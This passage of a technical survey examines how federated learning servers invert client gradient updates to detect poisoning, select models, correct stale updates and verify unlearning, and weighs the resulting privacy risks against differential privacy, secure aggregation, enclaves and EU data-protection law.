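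In *FedREDefense* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024), the server checks whether each update could have come from real training, without comparing clients. It searches for a small synthetic dataset that would produce the update, and rejects the client if even the best match leaves a large error.

A layer with two neurons, no biases and one training example shows why this can work. Each neuron's weight gradient is its error times the input, so the two gradients must be multiples of each other. Gradients of (2, 4) and (1, 2) fit the input (1, 2) with errors of 2 and 1. If an attacker sends (2, 4) and (1, −2) instead, no single example fits, and the closest match has a squared error of about 2.9. But the server could match these gradients perfectly with two synthetic examples, so the test only works if the synthetic dataset is small compared with the layer.

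According to Xie and colleagues, the defence filtered out model poisoning attacks on three datasets, even with very uneven data and many malicious clients. In these attacks, clients write a harmful update directly. The check should be much less effective against a client that trains normally on mislabelled or triggered images, because that client's update did come from real training. FedInv's best result was against this kind of attack.

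### Choosing between versions of a model

The method most similar to reward estimation comes from a setting without attackers. In Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), *Federated Class-Incremental Learning*, clients keep encountering new classes, as hospitals did when COVID-19 appeared. A model that trains on new classes tends to forget old ones. Clients can limit this by training the new model to imitate an earlier version, but they first need to know which version was best, and that is hard to judge when each client has seen only some of the classes.

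A separate proxy server makes this choice with inverted data:

1. When a client detects new classes, it picks the most typical image of each one and distorts it slightly.
2. It computes the gradient of each distorted image on a small four-layer network and sends these gradients to the proxy server.
3. The proxy server shuffles the gradients from all clients, reads the labels from their signs and reconstructs the images by gradient matching.
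4. In each round, it measures the shared model's accuracy on these images and keeps the best version for the clients to imitate.

Inversion is much easier here than in ordinary training because the clients cooperate by computing each gradient from a single image, in a single step, on a small network. Sending a gradient instead of the image therefore hides little from the proxy server, and any privacy the client has comes from the distortion.

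Dong and colleagues tested the system with and without the proxy server, averaging over three runs with different random seeds. Removing the proxy server reduced average accuracy from 66.9% to 64.6% on CIFAR-100, from 57.0% to 52.8% on a subset of ImageNet, and from 54.9% to 50.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. This is better evidence for the value of inverted data than the reward experiments, because the two versions differ only in the proxy server. But it doesn't show how much accuracy the system lost by using rough images instead of real ones.

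The proxy server also has few images. If ten clients each send one image per class for six new classes, it has 60. As with a small set of root data, this makes small differences between rounds hard to see. A follow-up, *No One Left Behind* (2023), concedes that the reconstructed images are too few to select the best model accurately, so its proxy server generates additional variations of their features.

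### Bringing late updates up to date

Servers that don't wait for slow clients receive late updates, computed on an old model, and commonly give them less weight. Wang and Gao (2025), in *Tackling Intertwined Data and Device Heterogeneities in Federated Learning with Unlimited Staleness*, point out that slow clients may hold the rarest data. After a disaster, for instance, the phones with pictures of the worst damage may have the worst connections. In a test on disaster photographs, giving late updates less weight led to lower accuracy than treating all updates equally.

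Their server instead estimates what the client would have sent if it had been on time. It looks for invented examples $\hat{D}$ that lead from the old shared model to the weights the client returned, then trains the current model on them:

$$\hat{D} = \arg\min_{D}\; d\big(T(w_{\text{old}}, D),\, w_k\big), \qquad \hat{w}_k = T(w_{\text{now}}, \hat{D})$$

Here $T(w, D)$ is the result of the client's local training from weights $w$ on data $D$, $d$ measures the difference between two sets of weights, and $\hat{w}_k$ replaces the late weights $w_k$.

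Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, predicts $wx$ and uses half the squared error as its loss. The client's example has input 1 and target 2, and the learning rate is 1. The client computes its gradient at a weight of 0 and gets −2, so its update would raise the weight by 2. By the time the update arrives, other clients have already moved the weight to 1.5. Adding 2 gives 3.5, which overshoots the value of 2 that fits the client's example. If the server recovers the example, it can compute the gradient at 1.5, which is −0.5, and move the weight to 2.

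However, an example with input 2 and target 1 would have produced the same gradient of −2 at the old weight. At a weight of 1.5 its gradient is 4, so a server that recovered this example would lower the weight instead of raising it. A real update has many more values, which rules out most of these alternatives, but the inverted data still has to produce gradients similar to those of the client's data on a model that wasn't used to recover it.

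An older method uses a first-order formula to estimate the fresh gradient from the late one, without invented data. Its error, measured as cosine distance from the true fresh update, grew from 0.08 at a delay of five rounds to 0.53 at 50 rounds. Inversion reduced the error by up to half.

In the main experiments, 100 clients trained together, and the ten with the most examples of one class were 40 rounds late. The table gives the final accuracy on that class.

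| Dataset | Late updates count less | Best other method | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 39.2% | 57.6% | 61.2% |
| Clothing | 30.1% | 50.3% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.6% | 25.9% | 29.4% |
| Disaster photographs | 61.2% | 72.3% | 75.4% |

The "best other method" was usually little better than treating late updates like any others, so inversion gained roughly three to five points over doing almost nothing about the delay. Inversion made no difference when clients held fairly similar data, and a difference of less than one point when the delay was ten rounds. When clients gradually replaced their handwritten digits with photographs of house numbers and the delay was 100 rounds, it reached 61% against 40% for the best alternative. But when the data changed at the slowest rate Wang and Gao tested, inversion did about three points worse than using the late updates unchanged.

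Inversion also stops being useful as training goes on. The shared model changes less and less, so updates that arrive late become more accurate, while the error from inversion remains. The server therefore has to go back to using those updates directly. In one test, accuracy was 59% if the server never switched, about 68% if it switched abruptly and 70% if it switched gradually.

To save computing time, the server matches only the 5% of values with the largest magnitudes. This cut search iterations by 80% and raised the estimation error only from 0.28 to 0.31. If a client's data hasn't changed, starting from the examples found last time saves another 43%.

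The server also inverts an update only if its direction is unusual compared with updates from punctual clients, which suggests that the client holds data no other client has. This test was right 75% of the time in round 20 and 95% in round 800. FedInv treats unusual clients as suspects, whereas this method gives them extra attention. A server doing both would need some way to tell rare data from harmful data.

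Wang and Gao present the 5% rule as a privacy measure too. They tested it on single CIFAR-10 images after one training step, which is the easiest case for an attacker. A classifier recognised 88% of the images that the server recovered after discarding 30% of the values, but only 11% after it discarded 95%, about the same as for random noise. Labels were harder to hide. The server recovered 86% of them from the full update, 67% from the largest 5% of values, and 46% when noise was added as well, which lowered the model's accuracy by about 3%. But the server receives the whole update before discarding any values, so the rule protects clients only if the server chooses to follow it.

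A newer method, *FedSteer* (2026), handles very late updates with cached gradients and corrective projections, without inventing data. At a moderate level of unevenness, it beat the best competing methods by 7.8%. A direct comparison with Wang and Gao's method would help show whether inversion is worth using.

### Inverting the shared model's own history

The server can also apply this approach to all its clients at once. Pi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *DYNAFED*, save the shared model from each of the first few rounds. Their server then looks for a small synthetic dataset $(X, y)$ that would move a model along the same path:

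$$\min_{X, y}\; \mathbb{E}_t\Big[ d\big(T(w^t, X, y),\; w^{t+s}\big) \Big]$$

Here $T$ trains the model from round $t$ on the synthetic data, and $w^{t+s}$ is the shared model $s$ rounds later. In every later round, the server averages the clients' models and then briefly trains the result on the synthetic data. This helps correct the average when clients with very different data change the model in different directions.

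The early rounds suit this method because the model changes most then, and the server has to create the data only once. Pi and colleagues report that training with the synthetic data is faster and more stable. They don't expect it to replace the real data, since there is much less of it and the search never matches the path perfectly.

Unlike FedInv, this method needs only the shared models, so it should be compatible with secure aggregation. The synthetic data also mixes information from many clients, but this means the server cannot tell whose influence it is reproducing. If some clients sent poisoned updates in the early rounds, the synthetic data would probably carry part of their effect into every later round.

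### Checking that a model has forgotten

In federated unlearning, a client asks for the influence of some of its data to be removed from the model, and an auditor may want proof that this happened. One proposed proof is the difference between the gradients before and after the removal, but *Verifiably Forgotten?* (2025) shows that this difference can be inverted to reveal the data the client wanted removed.

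The attacker is an auditor who follows the protocol and does not know the model's architecture. With the server's help, the auditor can get gradients for any example from both the original and the unlearned model. The attack then works much like Learning to Invert, except that the network learns to reconstruct examples from compressed differences between the two gradients instead of from defended gradients. *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (2025) also targets forgotten data.

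## Does a server that inverts gradients breach its clients' privacy?

Zhao and colleagues call the inversion step in FedInv "privacy-respecting", and Li and colleagues write that their server, which also inverts updates, learns about client data "without breaking the privacy condition in FL". Both claims rely on the inverted data being too poor to reveal anything private, but the defences work only if the same data carries useful information about the clients.

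### The case for

Li and colleagues argue that their server learns only "ambiguous data". The server distorts the inverted images, mixes them with generated ones and releases none of them. The images affect the shared model only through the policy, which outputs three settings per round. Someone who studied the finished model would be very unlikely to recover an inverted image through those settings.

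The server also computes the images from updates it already holds, so by the data processing inequality the images can't contain more information about the clients than the updates do. On this view, a client takes the privacy risk when it sends the update, whatever the server does next.

The clients also benefit when the server stops poisoning, because a backdoor harms everyone who uses the model. Stopping poisoning may also prevent some privacy breaches, since dishonest clients can use poisoned updates to expose other clients' examples.

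### The case against

A server that inverts updates for defence reconstructs its clients' data, which is what clients fear from an honest-but-curious server. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe such reconstruction as "breaking the privacy promise of FL", even when the server leaves the model unaltered. Defenders of the practice can reply that the server means no harm, but clients cannot check its intentions or what it does with the images afterwards.

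Tools that help clients detect attacks don't detect a server that only inverts the gradients it receives. Carletti and colleagues look for improbable patterns in the weights and unusual changes in the loss and gradients, and *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a detector that analyses the model's weights before local training begins. Both look for signs that the server has tampered with the model, and this server hasn't.

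Inversion adds no information to what the server already holds, but it can still breach clients' privacy, just as a postal service breaches its customers' privacy if it opens the letters it carries. Inversion also turns updates, which few people could interpret, into pictures that anyone can look at. At 32 images per round, Li and colleagues' server would collect 1,600 images of digits in 50 rounds, or 3,200 CIFAR-10 images in 100 rounds. These images could be browsed by employees, copied by thieves or demanded by courts.

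### Blurring comes too late

Li and colleagues' server reconstructs the images, cleans them with a denoiser and then distorts them. The denoiser is meant to make the images clearer, so the server holds the clearest version it can produce before it applies any protection. The distortion can protect clients from someone who obtains the images later, provided the server deletes the earlier versions, but it can't protect clients from the server itself.

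Some distortions are also easy to undo. The server can reverse a rotation because it knows which one it applied. If it stores 25 copies of an image, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.3, averaging them reduces the standard deviation to 0.06.

Mixing in generated images may not dilute the private data much either. According to the paper's appendix, the generators are trained on inverted examples, with 25 altered copies of each for digits and 250 for CIFAR-10. Generative models tend to memorise examples repeated many times in training, so some generated images could closely resemble inverted ones.

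To keep the server from seeing clear images at all, the client would have to distort its update before sending it.

### The evidence that the images reveal nothing

Zhao and colleagues support their claim with one figure. They inverted one client's update in one round, with a batch of ten images and 700 steps of gradient descent, for a small convolutional network and a logistic regression model. The resulting images look nothing like the originals. From this they conclude that nobody can infer private information from the inverted data in any round.

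The figure shows only the output of FedInv's own inversion, which uses made-up labels and treats many training steps as one. The server could run a stronger attack on the same update. FedInv may make such an attack easier, because it requires clients to report their batch size and number of passes, which a server needs to simulate their training.

The conclusion also conflicts with the way FedInv works. Zhao and colleagues write that the distance between two clients' inverted data can partly reflect how different their training data is. The server therefore learns which clients hold similar data and which hold unusual data. This reveals much less than a photograph would, but a hospital might not want others to know that its patients differ from everyone else's.

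Li and colleagues show a few reconstructed images before and after denoising but don't measure how much the images reveal. No standard test exists for this. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, found no consensus on how to define such attacks or measure the quality of the reconstructions.

### What a poor image can reveal

An image that looks unlike the original can still reveal whose data it came from, what kind of data it is, or something about the person in it.

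Suppose a client trains on a picture with four pixels, (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2), and the server inverts the client's update to get (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4). Every pixel is wrong by at least 0.2, and the PSNR is about 12 decibels, which would normally count as a failed reconstruction. But someone with the inverted picture could still use it to tell which of two pictures the client trained on. If the two are the true picture and (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7), their squared distances from the inverted picture are 0.26 and 0.75, so the true one is easy to identify. This is a membership inference attack, which determines whether a particular example was in the training data. The server could do the same test more accurately with the update itself, but anyone who later obtained the inverted pictures could do it without the update.

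In an example from *Beyond Gradients* (2022), a reconstructed face had a PSNR of about 21 decibels but lacked the facial features needed to recognise the person. A viewer could still try to judge the person's gender and age.

Labels can be more sensitive than pixels. If a phone contributes to a model that recognises skin diseases, the label "melanoma" reveals a possible diagnosis even if the inverted picture is a grey smudge. The server must learn or guess the labels to compute a loss.

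The conflict between privacy and reward estimation is especially clear under one common measure of leakage. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), a survey of attacks that reconstruct training data, describes a test that uses a separate classifier trained on the same private data. The more reconstructed images this classifier labels correctly, the more the attack has exposed. Images are useful for estimating rewards only if a good model can tell which class they belong to, so inverted data that works well for the defence will usually show high leakage on this test.

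Not every such image is harmful. Learning that at least one of 100 clients has pictures of trucks reveals hardly anything private. The harm depends largely on whether the server can connect an image or a label to a particular client. A server that runs FedInv always can, because it inverts each client's update separately.

### If clients add noise first

Differential privacy provides a precise version of the argument that inversion adds nothing. Suppose clients run a differentially private procedure $A$ on their data $D$ and send the result to the server, which applies any function $f$ to it. Write $f^{-1}(S)$ for all the results that $f$ turns into an output in the set $S$. Then

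$$P(f(A(D)) \in S) = P(A(D) \in f^{-1}(S)) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(A(D') \in f^{-1}(S)) + \delta,$$

and the last probability equals $P(f(A(D')) \in S)$. The output of $f$ therefore has the same guarantee as the update. This property is called post-processing. Here $f$ could be gradient matching followed by denoising, reward estimation and policy training, and the server could use any public data or generative model along the way. None of it would weaken the guarantee.

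The noise has to be in place before the server receives anything it can invert, so the clients must add it, not the server.

But the noise also spoils the inverted data. Suppose the server has narrowed a client's update down to two opposite vectors of length 1, and the client has added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value. The server's best guess is the vector closer to the noisy update, and it is right with probability $\Phi(1/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$.

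| Noise $\sigma$ | Chance of picking the right candidate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 5 | 58% |

With a $\sigma$ of 5, the server does little better than chance at choosing between two candidates, and in a real inversion it must search a vast number of possible images. With a $\sigma$ of 0.1, both the server and an attacker can identify the right candidate.

There seems to be little room between these extremes. In Hayes and colleagues' tests, gradient inversion worked well only when $\varepsilon$ was above 100. Even at 100, the guarantee allows a result to be about $10^{43}$ times more likely with a person's data than without it, which is no limit in practice. Unlike their attacker, a real server doesn't know the other training examples, so it would probably need even weaker noise to get usable images.

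In principle, a server could still learn about the whole group from noisy updates, because the noise averages out over many clients while what they have in common remains. But if the aim is to estimate a loss, clients can report their losses directly, which requires far less noise.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

FedInv can't run under secure aggregation, which hides the separate updates it needs. Li and colleagues' inversion could still work, since their appendix describes inverting a combined gradient, but the defence it tunes also needs the separate updates.

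One compromise is to sum the updates in small groups. The server applies robust aggregation to the group sums without receiving any single client's update. The table shows what happens when 100 clients, ten of them malicious, form random groups and each client uses a batch of 128 images.

| Clients per group | Images behind each sum | Groups with at least one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 10% |
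| 3 | 384 | 27% |
| 5 | 640 | 42% |
| 10 | 1,280 | 67% |

Larger groups make inversion harder, but more of the sums then include an attacker's contribution. The median tolerates harmful values only while they are a minority, so groups of ten would be too large here, and groups of five leave little margin.

*SMTFL* (2025) puts clients in groups of three and doesn't need inversion. One client splits its gradient into two parts, which hide the gradients of the other two. For example, if the three gradients are 5, 2 and 4, and the second client splits its 2 into 30 and −28, the server could receive 35 and −24, which add up to the correct total of 11. The server then checks how each group's sum affects the shared model's performance and removes the influence of harmful groups. In tests on four datasets, the method located more than 95% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged at most 5% of honest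 ones. A server can therefore look for poisoners without seeing separate updates, although a sum over three clients hides each of them much less well than a sum over thousands.

### Asking clients to agree

A server could limit inversion to the updates of clients who have agreed to it, such as the testers at Google and Mozilla who accept weaker privacy. Li and colleagues also cite work on hybrid differential privacy, in which some users voluntarily share their data.

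If clients agree to share their data, though, the server could ask them for a few examples, which would be more accurate than ones reconstructed from gradients. Inversion might still make sense if the client software can't upload examples, but that is a weak reason to accept less accurate data.

Volunteers may also differ from other clients, and attackers can volunteer. Suppose ten of 100 clients are malicious and all ten volunteer, while only ten of the 90 honest clients do. Half of the data the server reconstructs would then come from attackers.

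In cross-silo training, the client that agrees to inversion may not be the person the data describes. A hospital can agree, for example, but the images show its patients. If a patient later withdrew consent, the server would have to find and delete the images derived from their records, and probably retrain any generator trained on those images.

### Inverting only combined updates

The server could also invert only the combined update. This works with secure aggregation, and it doesn't link a recovered image to a particular client. The server could go further and use only the difference between successive shared models, as DYNAFED does. Every participating client receives those models, so the server would learn nothing from them that a client couldn't also work out.

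If the server saw only the clients' combined update, the data it recovered by inversion would be poorer, because gradient matching rarely separates the images behind such an update. Attackers' examples would be mixed with everyone else's, and the server couldn't trace them to a client.

Combining updates does not always hide individuals either. An unusual example can dominate the sum, and a sum over three hospitals hides little, especially if robust aggregation discards one of the updates.

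### Running the inversion in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that hides its data even from the machine's owner. An operator could use one to compute the reward without seeing any images:

1. The operator publishes the program and loads it into the enclave.
2. The chip signs a hash of the loaded program.
3. Each client checks that the hash matches the published program, then encrypts its update with a key that only the enclave can use.
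4. The enclave decrypts the updates, combines them, inverts them and measures the model's loss on the inverted data.
5. It outputs the combined update and the reward, and deletes everything else.

This would also resolve the conflict with secure aggregation, because the enclave could compare and trim individual updates without the operator seeing them. Google already uses protected hardware to collect statistics from phones, so the approach is realistic, though none of the defences described here has been built this way.

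The reward itself can leak information. A dishonest operator could ask the enclave to score a model that has a high loss only on one person's face, then read from the reward whether that face was in the data. To prevent this, the published program would have to refuse to score any model it hadn't produced. Another safeguard is to keep the policy inside the enclave too, so that the operator sees only the policy's three settings.

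A reward computed from inverted data may need much more noise than an average of losses that clients report. Suppose the enclave limits each loss to the range from 0 to 5 and averages over 32 images inverted from a combined update. Changing one client's data changes the combined update, which could change all 32 images, so the reward could move by as much as 5. One client among 100 could move an average of reported losses by only 0.05, so the reward from inverted data might need 100 times as much noise for the same privacy guarantee.

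Clients would also have to trust the hardware. Enclaves can leak secrets through side channels, such as the time a computation takes or the traces it leaves in the processor's memory. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract protected data and keys from Intel's enclaves.

The enclave also removes much of the reason for inversion. Clients who trust it with their updates could also send it a few encrypted real examples, which would give a more accurate loss than reconstructed ones. Inversion would remain useful mainly where rules or promises forbid examples from leaving the device in any form, and clients might reasonably doubt that reconstructing the examples elsewhere respects such a rule.

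### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It is not obvious whether an update qualifies. In *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and Spain's data protection agency advise against assuming that updates are anonymous. They say the organisation responsible for each system should ask from the start whether anyone could extract information about an individual from the updates. They add that reconstructing the training data may not be possible in most cases.

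A server that uses inversion for defence can't easily rely on that last point, because its defence depends on extracting information from updates. If a client is one person's phone and the server knows whose it is, the extracted information will often be personal data. A poor-quality image can still be personal data, since even wrong information about an identifiable person can be.

The GDPR also requires organisations to collect personal data only for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. An operator could argue that protecting a model against poisoning is part of training it. Whether a new use is compatible depends partly on the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences for people and the safeguards in place. Further restrictions apply to medical data. Organisations must also limit personal data to what they need,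 so inversion is harder to justify if public examples or reported losses would protect the model equally well.

The EDPS paper treats reconstruction as a risk that people should be told about, and doesn't discuss inversion as a defence. It presents the limits on re-purposing data as an advantage of federated learning. The safeguards it lists include secure aggregation, trusted execution environments and differential privacy, with the warning that "no PET [privacy-enhancing technology] is a silver bullet". The paper is a technical briefing, not an official policy position.

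The EU's definition of personal data may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), information would count as personal data only for a holder who can identify the person by means reasonably available to it. If a group of hospitals trained a model together, a server that reconstructed a scan without a name might then argue that the scan was not personal data in its hands, because only the hospital could identify the patient.

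The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change in February 2026 (LexisNexis, *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes*, 2026). In October, the member states agreed to keep the existing definition in their negotiating position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, and on 19 November a coalition including the French human rights group LDH was still urging lawmakers to protect citizens' rights (*Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). The existing definition applies until the EU adopts a new text.
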